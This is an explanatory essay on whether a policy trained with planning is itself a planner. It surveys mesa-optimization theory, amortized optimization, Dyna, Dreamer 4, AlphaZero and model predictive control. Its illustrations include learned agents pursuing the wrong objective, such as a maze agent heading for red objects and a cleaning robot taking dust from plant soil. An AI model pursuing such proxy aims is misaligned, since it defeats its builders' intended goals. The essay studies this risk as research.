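# Whether planning done during training makes a learned policy a planner

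## The question and the ideas it rests on

In machine learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions from what it observes. Training produces this rule by automatically adjusting it over many trials until the system does well at some task. Some training methods plan during this process, which means they predict what would follow from various actions, work out which actions are good and train the policy to choose them. The policy can then act well without predicting anything itself. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their builders intend, disagree about what makes a learned system an optimizer, and so about how to classify such a policy. Some consider it only the product of a planner, while others consider it close enough to a planner to count as one. The disagreement bears on a worry in the field about "mesa-optimizers",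 which are learned systems that run an optimization of their own.

### Two agents in a corridor

Suppose an agent is in a corridor of seven cells, numbered 1 to 7. It starts in one of the five inner cells and moves one cell left or right at each step. An episode, meaning a single run from start to finish, ends when the agent reaches cell 1 or cell 7. The agent earns 4 points for reaching cell 1 or 10 for reaching cell 7, and loses 1 point for each step it takes.

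A calculating agent stands in cell 4 and uses its description of the corridor to work out the two ways of leaving. Going right takes three steps and ends in cell 7, for a total of 10 − 3 = 7. Going left also takes three steps and ends in cell 1, for a total of 4 − 3 = 1. Turning back only adds steps, so no other route can beat the better of these two. The agent compares 7 with 1 and moves right. In cell 5 it repeats the calculation, finds 8 against 0, and moves right again.

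Now put a table agent in cell 4. It holds a list with one entry for each inner cell, finds the entry for cell 4, which is the word "right", and moves right. It compares nothing, and it has no description of the corridor from which it could get anything to compare. The comparison took place earlier, for every inner cell, and only the winning word went into the list:

| Cell | Going right | Going left | Entry in the list |
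|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 4 − 1 = 3 | right |
| 3 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4 − 2 = 2 | right |
| 4 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 4 − 3 = 1 | right |
| 5 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 4 − 4 = 0 | right |
| 6 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 4 − 5 = −1 | right |

From cell *k*, the route to the right is worth *k* + 3 and the route to the left is worth 5 − *k*. The right route is worth more whenever *k* is greater than 1, which is true of all five inner cells, so the list is correct everywhere. Nobody who watched only the moves could tell the two agents apart. Are both of them planners?

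The essay *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* says that lookup tables often come up as a counter-example to the idea that anything which behaves like an agent must have the structure of an agent inside. The corridor is a rather extreme example. All five entries in the list are the same, so one instruction, "always go right", can replace them. That instruction looks even less like a planner than the list did, yet no planner could do better in this corridor. Good behaviour alone is therefore weak evidence of planning.

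### What the calculating agent has and the table agent lacks

The calculating agent uses an objective, a world model and a search when it chooses a move. The objective ranks outcomes, here by payment minus steps. The world model is a representation that predicts what follows from an action. The search generates two or more candidate actions or plans, scores them against the objective and keeps the best.

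*World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), defines a world model as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes over time and how the change depends on the agent's actions. Formally, the model takes the present state and an action and gives probabilities for the next state, the next observation and the reward, which is the number the agent collects at each step. In the corridor the predictions are certain. Given cell 4 and a step to the right, the model returns cell 5 and a reward of −1; given cell 6 and a step to the right, it returns cell 7 and a reward of 10 − 1 = 9. Zidan and colleagues note that researchers who train agents often use the term only in this sense, while others mean a general-purpose simulator that supports reasoning about causes and about what might have happened. The narrow sense is enough here.

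The table agent has no objective, model or search when it moves. All three did exist earlier, in whatever process filled the list. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards), contains a procedure that would do the job. It keeps a number for every pair of a cell and a step, and it repeats three operations:

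1. Pick a pair at random.
2. Query the world model for the reward and the next cell.
3. Move the stored number towards that reward plus the best number stored for the next cell.

Suppose each update replaces the old number. A step right from cell 6 gets 9. A step right from cell 5 costs 1 and leads to a cell whose best number is 9, so it gets 8. Further updates give 7, 6 and 5 for steps right from cells 4, 3 and 2. In every cell, the number for a step left settles 2 below the number for a step right. For example, a step left from cell 4 gets 5 rather than 1, because the agent could still turn round afterwards. Once the numbers have settled, the list needs only the word with the higher number for each of the five cells.

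All of that happens during training, while some process is still shaping the policy. Runtime is when the finished system is in use. Both agents have a policy, since a policy is any rule from observations to actions, whether a list, a formula or a long computation that includes a search. Only the table agent has a reactive policy, which maps its input, and any memory it has, to an action without comparing possible futures.

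### Planning to act now and planning in advance

Reinforcement learning has standard names for the two uses of a model. Decision-time planning, which the calculating agent does, uses predictions of consequences to choose the next action. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a computation whose output is a single action for the current state; the agent usually discards the values it computed along the way and plans again at the next state.

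Background planning uses a world model to improve a policy, or stored estimates of how good each action is, across many situations at once. It does not choose the present action. When the agent acts, it only consults the policy or estimates it already has. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, observes that systems that plan this way typically do not use the model when they act.

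Planning can continue after training stops. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, keeps its trained networks fixed at runtime and still runs a tree search before each move. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) contrasts the computation such search requires with the smaller amount needed by an amortized policy, which has learned to give directly the answers that an optimization would otherwise compute case by case. The five-word list is about the simplest possible amortized policy. To tell whether a system with a frozen network plans, one has to know what the whole system does between receiving an observation and producing an action.

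### Why anyone asks

The vocabulary for the alignment question comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). A base optimizer is the training process that selects a policy for its score on a training objective. It is usually gradient descent, which makes many small changes to a network's parameters, each in a direction that improves the score. A mesa-optimizer is a learned model that itself runs an optimization, and its mesa-objective is the objective it uses to choose among its candidates. The mesa-objective is whatever the base optimizer found that led to good performance in training, and no programmer writes it down.

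That leaves room for a mismatch, which Hubinger and colleagues illustrate with a maze. The training objective gives an agent 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in the training mazes is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same score, so training cannot favour one over the other. If the agent is then placed in mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red, it may go to the doors, or it may navigate every maze competently to a red object that is not a door. In the second case, the agent is still good at mazes but has the wrong aim. A system that competently pursues the wrong objective is much more worrying than one that stops working, especially if it is highly competent.

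Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to keep pursuing its mesa-objective in unfamiliar conditions, because it computes its behaviour from that objective. For example, the calculating agent turns round if the payment in cell 1 rises far enough and its model includes the change. The table agent keeps walking right until somebody gives it a new list. If the danger lies in this flexibility, it matters a great deal whether a policy plans or only carries the results of earlier planning.

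### Two answers

One answer is that a system is a planner only if it plans at runtime. Hubinger and colleagues take this side for optimizers. They require an internal search, and they hold that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how it behaves. Their example is a bottle cap. It keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched through possible shapes for one that would, but the cap itself runs no optimization. By the same reasoning, the process that filled the list did the planning, and the table agent only reads the result. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* gives this answer some support from ordinary usage in the field, since it uses the word "planning" only for the computation that starts from a model and produces a new or better policy, and the list is the output of such a computation.

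The other answer is that a policy counts as a planner if it embodies the results of planning and steers towards the outcome that the planning picked out. Unlike the bottle cap, the table agent ends up in cell 7 from any starting point inside the corridor, even if it is pushed back from cell 5 to cell 3 along the way. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski grants that nobody need worry about bottle caps, but he objects that the 2019 definition covers only systems that select among candidates and leaves out those that control an outcome, including powerful ones. A thermostat is a simple example of control.

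Another argument for counting such a policy as a planner comes from the theory of planning. Alver and Precup point out that decision-time and background planning both take a model and a policy and return a policy that is better according to the model. If they are the same kind of operation, it can seem arbitrary to classify the resulting agent by when the operation took place. But this description covers the operation and not its output, so someone who holds the runtime view can accept that planning produced the policy without accepting that the policy itself plans.

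Each answer also has its own problems. Those who require search at runtime have to explain what a search looks like inside a neural network, where nobody has labelled the candidates or the scores. They also assume that search makes a system's aims coherent enough to be dangerous, but Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Those who count embodied planning have to say how much steering is enough. Without a limit, the thermostat would count as a planner, and perhaps the rule "always go right" would too.

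The dispute is partly about the word "planner", which probably fits the runtime answer better. The rest is about whether the danger in the maze example requires a search at runtime, or whether a policy with only stored answers could head for the red objects just as reliably.

### The order of judgement

Someone judging a particular policy does best to establish first when planning took place and whether any still takes place in the system as people use it, because these facts do not depend on any definition. Records of how engineers built and trained the system often settle much of this. The next step is to apply the definition that requires search at runtime, which is stricter and gives the clearer answer, and then the definitions that do not require search, to see whether the answer changes. A comparison with animal instinct is useful at that stage, because the selection that shaped an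 instinct also happened long before the animal acts.

In the corridor example, anyone can settle the question by reading the list. A large neural network can't be read as easily, so the judge has to estimate how many answers it could store, then run tests that distinguish a policy that recalls its answers from one that computes them. Only after these tests is it worth asking how the label affects the precautions the system needs.

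## Establishing when the planning happened

A finished policy seldom shows how it was produced. The table agent's list would be the same if the agent had walked the corridor a few hundred times without a planner and kept the actions that brought the most reward. The evidence has to come from how engineers built the system. At each stage, from the first data to the moment of action, one can ask where the world model is, when a search uses it, what the search contributes to the table entries or network weights, and what computation still runs between an observation and an action.

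### Solving each case or learning the answers

In 2022–23 Beren Millidge, an AI safety researcher, set out a distinction between direct and amortized optimization that other alignment writers soon took up. A direct optimizer works out the best action for the situation in front of it. Write s for the situation, a for an action or a whole plan, and J(a; s) for how well a would turn out in s. The direct optimizer computes

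a⋆(s) = argmax_a J(a; s)

each time it meets a situation, where "argmax" means the a with the highest score. In the corridor, s is the cell k, and J gives the two route values, k + 3 and 5 − k.

Amortized optimization spends the effort beforehand, on a function π_φ whose answers depend on adjustable numbers φ. The function is usually a neural network and φ its weights. If solved examples exist, training looks for the φ that brings the function's answers closest to the solutions:

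φ⋆ = argmin_φ E_s[L(a⋆(s), π_φ(s))]

Here L measures the error and E_s is the average over the situations in training. If nobody has solved any examples, training can score the function's own answers instead:

φ⋆ = argmax_φ E_s[J(π_φ(s); s)]

Either way, the finished system only evaluates π_φ(s), using the φ found by optimization during training. The formula for acting does not optimize over actions a.

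Predicting a solution with a trained model can be much faster than computing it from scratch. Amos (2023), in *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization*, gives the example of a network that models images, whose training requires solving a small optimization problem for every image. Solving a batch of 1,024 of these problems took 8 seconds, while a trained model produced solutions of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds. Amos writes the general problem as y⋆(x) ∈ argmin_y f(y; x), where the model learns to predict y⋆(x) from the context x. Many policies in reinforcement learning fit this description, with x as the state, y as the action, and f as the negative of the action's estimated value.

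Because training works on an average over s, what s contained matters a good deal. Suppose the payment in cell 1 is a number m that can change. Going left from cell k is worth m + 1 − k, which beats going right when m is greater than 2k + 2. A policy trained only with m = 4 has learned to go right, and nothing in its training would make it respond to a sign showing that m is now 20. But if training varied m and displayed it, the policy could learn the threshold and turn left in cell 4 whenever m was above 10, still without tracing either route. So an amortized policy can respond to new payments if its training covered changes of that kind.

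The two training formulas can also lead to different policies. A car might be able to pass an obstacle equally well by steering one unit left or right. If the solved examples contain both in equal numbers, the single answer with the smallest average squared error is 0, which steers the car straight into the obstacle. Training on J would avoid that answer.

Millidge first stated the distinction for a statistical problem, estimating hidden parameters θ from a data point x. Readers found faults in the formulas, but none of their corrections changes the distinction itself. An early version took the argmax of a loss, which should be minimised. The formula for the amortized case minimised over φ but labelled the result θ⋆. One reader also objected that the formula for the direct case compared a distribution over θ with a joint distribution over x and θ, a fairly mild fault, since for a fixed x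 the joint distribution differs from the intended one only by a constant factor. The same reader asked why the definition should begin with statistical inference when minimising a loss over possible actions would be enough, and the notation above follows that suggestion.

Millidge held that with unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds the best possible solution, while an amortized one finds only the best estimate its training examples allow. Another reader raised a more substantial objection, that the extra computing power could be used to make more examples. Most of the designs below use it this way.

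### Dyna

Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, learns its world model while it acts. After each real step it records which state and reward followed, and then it takes some number of imaginary steps inside the model. Each imaginary step is one round of the procedure that filled the corridor list, with a learned model in place of a given one. If the model returns reward r and next state y for action a in state x, the stored value changes as follows:

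Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + β[r + γ max_b Q(y, b) − Q(x, a)]

The number β sets the size of the adjustment, and γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Real steps change the table by the same rule, so the finished table does not show whether a value came from planning or from experience.

In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested a version of Dyna in a 6-by-9 maze, with 0, 10 or 100 imaginary steps for each real one. With 100, the system generally found and followed the shortest path by its fourth trip from start to goal. Halfway through the second trip, it had learned moves for much of the maze, while the system without imaginary steps had learned only the last move before the goal.

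*Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* describes execution as "fully reactive" because no planning comes between perception and action. Sutton also speaks of "execution-time planning" because the imaginary steps continue while the agent is in the maze. Both descriptions hold because planning overlaps with acting in time but the agent uses only stored values to get from an observation to an action. A Dyna agent with a value table compares the values stored for its current cell and takes the action with the largest, without making a new prediction.

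The overlap matters when the world changes. In another experiment, Sutton blocked the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. The systems that used the value table above found the new path after about 800 further steps, because real steps had corrected the model and imaginary steps had then rewritten the table. A copy of the table from step 1,000, with learning switched off, would have kept directing the agent towards the barrier. Background planning does not guarantee recovery, though. A version of Dyna that stored its policy separately from its values also kept taking imaginary steps, but it earned almost no reward after the change. For any system that keeps learning in use, evaluators therefore have to check both what happens before each action and whether planning continues in the background.

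### Dreamer

The Dreamer systems use neural networks where Dyna used tables. Their world model keeps an internal state, a list of numbers that summarises what has happened so far, and can update it in two ways. *Dr. Strategy* (2024), which uses a world model of this type, writes these as separate functions. A dynamics function predicts the next state from the last state and action alone, ŝ_t = dyn(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}). A representation function also uses the new observation, s_t = repr(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, x_t).

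During training, the policy learns from imagined trajectories (often called rollouts), which the dynamics function can produce for many steps without observations. When the agent acts in the real environment, the representation function updates the state from incoming observations, and the policy takes that state as input. The policy thus depends on part of the world model at runtime without rolling the model forward.

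Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 is a much larger version of the idea. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used it to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and the agent never touched the game during training. Its experience came from recordings of human play, about 2,500 hours of them according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field. Training has three phases:

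1. A transformer, the kind of network that also underlies language models, learns to predict the recorded video from the players' actions.
2. Small output networks, or heads, learn from the recordings to predict what a player does in a given task and what reward follows.
3. The transformer generates imagined play, with the policy head supplying the actions, and the policy head learns from the results.

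In the third phase, the reward head scores each imagined step and a value head estimates the rewards that would follow the end of the rollout. Together they give a return R_t for the action at step t. Training subtracts the value head's estimate at step t, v_t, to get A_t = R_t − v_t, which is positive when the return is higher than expected. It then makes actions with A_t ≥ 0 more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty that keeps the policy near the one it learned from human play. Only one rollout starts from each recorded situation, so training compares a single imagined future with an expectation rather than choosing the best of several. The policy improves gradually over many such comparisons.

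The transformer stays frozen throughout the third phase, so anything the policy retains from its imagined futures is stored in the policy head, a small network on top of the large transformer. To choose an action, the policy head takes the transformer's output for the current moment as input. It doesn't need any imagined frames, each of which would take four passes through the transformer.

In the second phase, Hafner and colleagues train the heads to predict actions and rewards up to eight steps ahead from a single transformer output. That output must therefore carry some information about what comes next. But it could describe only one likely course of play, with no alternative for the policy to consider, so this training doesn't by itself show that the policy plans.

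### AlphaZero and expert iteration

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, trains a neural network on the results of search. The program's world model is the rules of the game, which programmers wrote into it. The network takes a position and gives a probability p(a) for each move and an estimate v of who will win. A Monte Carlo tree search then looks ahead from the current position. Each repetition follows promising moves down a tree of possible continuations, adds a new position, gets the network's estimate for it and uses that estimate to update the values of the moves that led there. After hundreds of repetitions, the search has visited some moves far more often than others. Each move's share of the visits becomes its new probability, π(a), and these new probabilities are usually better than the network's own.

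AlphaZero plays against itself in this way and trains the network on the record. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, the loss for each position is

(z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a)

where z is the final result of the game. The first part pulls the estimate towards what happened, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. This is amortization with solved examples, except that π only approximates the ideal answer. The better network then guides a stronger search, which supplies better examples. Thomas Anthony and others developed the same loop for the board game Hex in 2017 and named it expert iteration, with the search as the expert and the network as its apprentice.

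Training puts the outcome of each search into the weights, but not the tree that produced it. Whether the system searches at runtime depends on a choice made after training. AlphaZero normally keeps its tree search when it plays, which makes it a decision-time planner. Someone could instead use the network alone and play its most probable move, which would make the same weights a reactive policy. That policy would be weaker, by an amount that depends on how much planning a policy can store. Keeping the search has practical advantages. Alver and Precup count the ability to improve on the trained policy at test time among the reasons modern decision-time planners can match or beat background planners.

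### Explicit model predictive control

Control engineers arrived at a similar arrangement without learning. Model predictive control (MPC) steers a machine or chemical plant by solving an optimization problem at every time step. From the current state, the controller uses equations of the system to predict the effects of input sequences and finds the best sequence within the system's limits. It applies the first input, then starts again. This is decision-time planning, and it can be too slow for fast machinery. Explicit MPC, which Alberto Bemporad and others published in 2002, solves the problem in advance for a range of states.

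A small case shows how. Suppose a state x should be at 0, and an input u between −1 and 1 moves it to x + u. Let the cost be (x + u)² + u², which penalises both the remaining distance and the effort. Ordinary MPC would minimise this cost afresh for every x it met. But setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −x/2 for every x at once, and the limits on u cut the formula off when x is more than 2 away from 0. The full solution has three pieces:

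- u = 1 when x is below −2;
- u = −x/2 when x is between −2 and 2;
- u = −1 when x is above 2.

When the equations and limits are linear and the cost function is quadratic in this way, the exact solution always consists of such pieces, though a realistic problem may need thousands of them. At runtime, the controller finds the piece that contains the current state and evaluates that piece's formula, without generating candidate inputs or predicting their effects.

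Explicit MPC is in one respect a cleaner case than the neural networks. It gives the same control input as ordinary MPC in every state that the solution covers, so the two controllers differ only in when the optimization happens, like the two agents in the corridor. A network trained to imitate a controller only approximates it. Amos explains that reinforcement learning researchers nonetheless almost always train a policy for such problems, because systems often need an action quickly and the optimization is too hard to solve in time.

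### A language model and a reward model

One of Millidge's readers gave an example from language models. Suppose developers have a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate a given answer to a question. They can use it in two ways.

The first is to train the language model with reinforcement learning until it tends to write answers that score well. This is amortization without solved examples. The reward model serves as J, and training adjusts the weights to raise the average score. Afterwards the language model writes a single answer, and the developers can leave the reward model out of the product. Trainers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The reader set this penalty aside to make the comparison exact.

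The other way is to leave the weights alone and search at runtime, by drawing n answers to each question, scoring them with the reward model and returning the one with the highest score. If one answer in ten is good and the reward model scores good answers above bad ones, 16 independent draws will yield a good answer with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. Every question then takes 16 answers' worth of computation.

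Developers can also combine the two by sampling many answers, keeping the best and training the language model to produce such answers on the first attempt. This is close to a round of expert iteration, with the sampling procedure as the expert. *Reinforcement Learning* compares Dreamer 4 with language models, which both learn first from a large store of recorded data and then from generated rollouts. It also notes that in a language model, the policy and the world model are the same network. A diagram may therefore label a "world model" that is not a separate part of the system.

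### Learned search and programmed search

Calling a system a "planner" tends to conflate two questions, whether it searches at runtime and whether that search was learned in training or written by programmers. AlphaZero runs a tree search before every move, but programmers wrote the search, and training changed only the network that guides it. Only a learned optimization makes a system a mesa-optimizer, so AlphaZero's tree search does not make its network one. The same is true of MuZero, which learns its world model instead of being given the rules, because programmers wrote its tree search too.

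A single procedure can also combine programmed and learned parts. In *Iterative Amortized Inference*, Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) study amortized models that refine an answer over several steps at runtime, so "amortized" need not mean that the answer comes from a single pass. Some of these models are learned optimizers, in which a network receives earlier attempts at a solution, along with information about how to improve them, and proposes the next attempt. Programmers wrote the loop, and training supplied the rule for what to do inside it. A language model that writes out three plans, discusses their drawbacks and picks one would go further in the same direction. Programmers wrote the loop that generates each word, but training produced the habit of listing and weighing plans, provided that the written comparison really determines the choice.

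Engineering records show every search that somebody programmed and whether it remains in the finished system, but they cannot show that training has produced no search inside a network's weights. Mittal and colleagues point to studies in which networks given examples as input behaved, under certain assumptions, as though they were running gradient descent internally, but it is unclear how far those findings extend. For Dreamer 4's policy or AlphaZero's network on its own, the records rule out a programmed search at runtime but not a learned one.

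The table applies both questions to each design. "No" in the third column means the known procedure contains no search between observation and action. The last column covers the planning or optimization known to occur before or during the design's use.

| Design | What training or offline work stores | Does a search run at runtime? | Was it learned or programmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna | Values of actions, and a learned model | No, though planning may continue in the background | Programmed |
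| Dreamer 4 | A policy head that reads a learned world model | No | Programmed, during training |
| AlphaZero with tree search | Move probabilities and estimates of positions | Yes | Programmed |
| AlphaZero's network alone | The same | No | Programmed, during training |
| MuZero | The same, and a learned model | Yes | Programmed |
| Ordinary MPC | Nothing | Yes | Programmed |
| Explicit MPC | A list of regions with a formula for each | No | Programmed, offline |
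| Language model trained towards a reward model | Weights that favour high-scoring answers | No | Programmed, during training |
| Language model with many samples, best one kept | A reward model, beside the language model | Yes | Programmed |
| Language model that writes out plans and chooses by comparing them | A habit of weighing plans | Yes | Learned, inside a programmed loop |

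## Applying the definition that requires search at runtime

Engineering records show which searches programmers wrote and when those searches run, but judging whether a policy is itself an optimizer also requires a definition of optimization. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of candidates for those that score well on an objective function it explicitly represents. A policy fails this runtime-search criterion if it lacks the internal search, the space of candidates or the explicitly represented objective.

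### The definition clause by clause

The bottle cap does not count because the search has to take place inside the system. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about image classifiers. Training optimizes a classifier for low error, but the classifier does not in general run an optimization of its own. Much the same is true of an amortized policy, which is trained using planning but does not in general search when it runs.

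Some policies search only in the everyday sense of the word. An explicit MPC controller has to find the region that contains the current state, perhaps among thousands. This is like finding the right row in a table, because each region either contains the state or doesn't, and the controller never ranks control inputs by what they would lead to.

The candidates can be outputs, plans, policies, strategies or anything similar, so a system can qualify by comparing single moves or whole routes. However, the system has to consider the alternatives, not just have them available. The table agent could move left in cell 4, but no part of the agent considers that move.

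The system also has to represent its objective explicitly. The calculating agent does this with its rule, payment minus steps. In an amortized policy, the objective J shapes the weights during training and is not used after that. For example, Dreamer 4's reward and value heads score imagined play during training, but the policy head chooses actions without using them.

The table agent fails on all three counts. Hubinger and colleagues make the general claim that a tabular model, which learns the correct output for every input independently, will never be a mesa-optimizer. That is right for a table that gives the complete answer in one lookup, but a machine that repeatedly applies a table of rules to a memory may be able to search. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, works this way and can run any search. Hubinger and colleagues expect memory to favour mesa-optimization,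 since a network that can store intermediate results has more time to complete a long computation. Deciding whether a policy with memory searches therefore requires examining the whole sequence of steps.

Under this definition, a neural network that learned from a planner is a mesa-optimizer if it learned to search, but not if it learned only a mapping from situations to actions, however much search went into its training examples. A network that learned to search without a planner in training would also be a mesa-optimizer. Planning during training may be a reason to suspect that a network does or does not search, but it is not part of the definition.

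### Why the line falls at runtime

A definition could instead look only at behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "behavioral objective" for the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimize. But arguably everything has a behavioral objective, including bricks, so having one does not distinguish planners from other things. For example, a bottle cap always achieves the maximum score on an objective that gives 1 if the cap does whatever it in fact does and 0 otherwise.

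In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger gave a further reason for looking inside a network. Two networks can behave identically on all the training data, one by searching and the other by following heuristics, and then behave very differently in new situations. Which one training produces depends on its inductive biases, meaning its tendency to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. These biases concern how a solution works internally, for example how simple it is. If "optimizer" names a kind of mechanism, researchers can ask whether that mechanism is simple enough for training to find.

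Daniel Filan, the host, objected that gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour and that researchers know little about the insides of networks, so behaviour might be easier to predict. Hubinger agreed with both observations, but maintained that researchers cannot tell the two networks apart by their behaviour in training. His argument is about which definition helps to forecast what training will produce, and he did not claim that behavioural definitions are wrong. The argument may be less useful to someone judging a finished policy.

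The most important reason for the line is that the two kinds of agent handle new situations differently. A search has to find a good action only for the case at hand, while training has to find heuristics that work in every case the policy might meet. If a wall appears between cells 5 and 6 of the corridor, a calculating agent whose model includes the wall finds that the right-hand route is closed and leaves through cell 1. The table agent walks to the wall and keeps pushing against it, losing a point each time.

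The condition about the model is a serious one. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, made this argument on an online forum, and one reader replied that search carries over to new cases only if the system correctly works out the available options, their consequences and the value of those consequences. The reader saw little reason to assume that a learned optimizer would do all three. The calculating agent also ends up pushing against the wall if its model leaves the wall out.

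Search may also be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherent aims, as Hubinger and colleagues concede in their footnote. They still consider it reasonable to assume that search provides enough structure for such aims.

An agent can search at every step and still act incoherently. For example, its objective might depend on its position, so that it ranks cell 7 highest when it is in cell 3 and cell 1 highest when it is in cell 4. In cell 3 it searches for a route to cell 7 and steps right into cell 4, where it searches for a route to cell 1 and steps back. It repeats these two moves forever, although each results from a proper search. The table agent, which does no search, reliably reaches cell 7. These are toy cases, and search and coherence may well go together in capable systems, but the definition does not guarantee that they do.

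### A budget of bits

Hubinger and colleagues support their view with a small mathematical model of where optimization is worth doing. They measure optimization in bits, each of which cuts a space of possibilities in half, so ten bits narrow 1,024 possibilities to one. A reader of the post pointed out that gradient descent does not literally halve anything. Another reader suggested measuring the share of all parameter settings that do at least as well as the trained one. If that share is one in a million, training has supplied about 20 bits.

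Suppose an environment contains N distinct situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on building a search that supplies x bits whenever the system acts, and the rest on tuning the policy directly. The tuning has to cover all N situations, so each gets (P − f(x))/N bits. The search can put all its x bits into whatever situation the system is in. If training ends up with the best division, the amount of runtime search is

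x* = argmax_x [(P − f(x))/N + x], with f(x) no greater than P.

Adding one bit of runtime search takes away roughly f′(x) bits of training, where f′ is the slope of f. Those bits would have contributed f′(x)/N in each situation. The extra bit of search is therefore worthwhile as long as f′(x) is less than N, and greater variety favors search.

Suppose P = 1,000 and f(x) = x². The slope of f is 2x, so the best x is N/2 until the budget runs out at x = √1,000, or about 31.6.

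| Number of situations, N | Bits from search at runtime | Bits from training, per situation | Total per situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 999.75 | 1,000.25 |
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 |
| 40 | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 |

With 100 situations, the formula N/2 gives a search size of 50, which would require 2,500 bits. Only 1,000 bits are available in training, enough for a search size of 31.6, and the search uses all of them. If they had all gone to tuning instead, each situation would have got 10 bits.

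The choice of f matters a good deal. With x², a tiny search needs almost no bits, so some search helps even when N is 1. A real search algorithm may be useless until most of its parts are in place, and Hubinger and colleagues note that gradient descent, which proceeds by small improvements, may never reach such an algorithm. A crude way to represent this is to add a fixed 400 bits for any search at all. The best search then gains N/4 − 400/N bits per situation over pure tuning, which is positive only when N is above 40. The best policy therefore contains no search when N is below 40 and about 20 bits of search when N is just above 40.

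The model adds the bits from training to the bits from search, but the sum holds only for situations that training covered. With ten situations, training supplies 97.5 of the 102.5 bits and search supplies the other 5. In an eleventh situation that again needs a completely different policy, the 97.5 bits from training are useless, and the policy has only the 5 from search. This answers an objection that someone who thinks the timing of planning is irrelevant could raise against the runtime criterion, which is that 5 bits out of 102.5 shouldn't decide what the policy is. With 100 situations, the policy does worse in familiar cases but has the same 31.6 bits in a new one.

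This answer depends on new situations having nothing in common with old ones. One reader of Hubinger and colleagues' post doubted that situations usually differ this much, citing GPT-2, an early language model that handled many tasks with one policy, predicting the next word. Where situations overlap, tuning for one helps with others. In the original corridor, where "always go right" covers every cell, N is effectively 1. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is vague, because one can divide an environment into situations at several levels of detail.

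Another reader disputed the assumption that the effort needed to build a search, f(x), does not depend on the environment. An efficient search usually exploits the structure of its problem, and some problems that are very hard in general are easy in special cases with the right structure. Hubinger conceded that the effort would vary somewhat, but expected environments to differ mostly in how much optimization they need. The reader had the opposite intuition, and they did not resolve the disagreement. Hubinger and colleagues call their analysis a toy model. It gives a reason to expect more search in more varied environments, but we cannot use it to tell whether a particular policy searches.

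### Penalties on running time

Search takes time whenever the system acts, while stored answers take up space. On AXRP, Hubinger compared the choice to memoization, a programming technique in which a function saves its results to avoid recomputing them. A table that behaves exactly like an optimizer must be very large, but it is fast. In a corridor of 1,000 cells, the table needs 998 entries, and the calculating agent has to predict 999 steps before each move to trace both routes. If the payment in cell 1 can take 100 values, a table with an entry for every combination of cell and payment grows to 99,800 entries, while the calculating agent still predicts 999 steps.

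Hubinger and colleagues infer that training will favour different policies depending on what it penalises. A penalty on description length, the amount of information needed to write a policy down, favours search, because a short procedure can replace a long list of answers. Training on a single maze may be enough if the maze is long and complicated, since a list of every turn may take up more space than a general method for finding paths. A process that looks for short programs could then produce a solver for all mazes. A penalty on running time instead favours doing more of the work during training and storing the results as heuristics.

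A policy can also be a simple rule, rather than a table or a search procedure. In the original corridor, "always go right" is both shorter and faster than a search procedure, so neither penalty favours search. Hubinger and colleagues give tic-tac-toe as an example of a game that simple rules solve perfectly. The trade-off between a table and a search arises only where no such rules exist.

The number of layers in a neural network limits how many steps it can compute in sequence. Hubinger thought that search could use successive layers to produce candidates and then refine them. He therefore agreed with Filan that selecting for shallow networks would work against search, even if the networks were very wide.

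Hubinger and colleagues use the same reasoning to conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates that compute with ones and zeros. Its size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. A circuit has no loops, so a longer search generally takes more gates, and they hope the smallest and shallowest circuits would solve the problem without searching.

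They call the conjecture speculative and offer no proof. The conjecture is less obvious for size than for depth, because a table written as a circuit also needs gates for its entries. With enough possible inputs, the table could need more gates than a search. But the entries can sit side by side, so a table for *n* yes-or-no inputs needs a depth of only about *n* + log₂ *n*, however many entries it has. A search might still be short enough to fit within that depth.

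Penalising running time can also backfire. If a mesa-optimizer arises anyway, the penalty may favour one that pursues a simple stand-in for the training objective, because doing so takes less computation. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger of stand-ins with a cleaning robot whose objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors well during training, but later it may find that the soil in a potted plant is a better source of dust.

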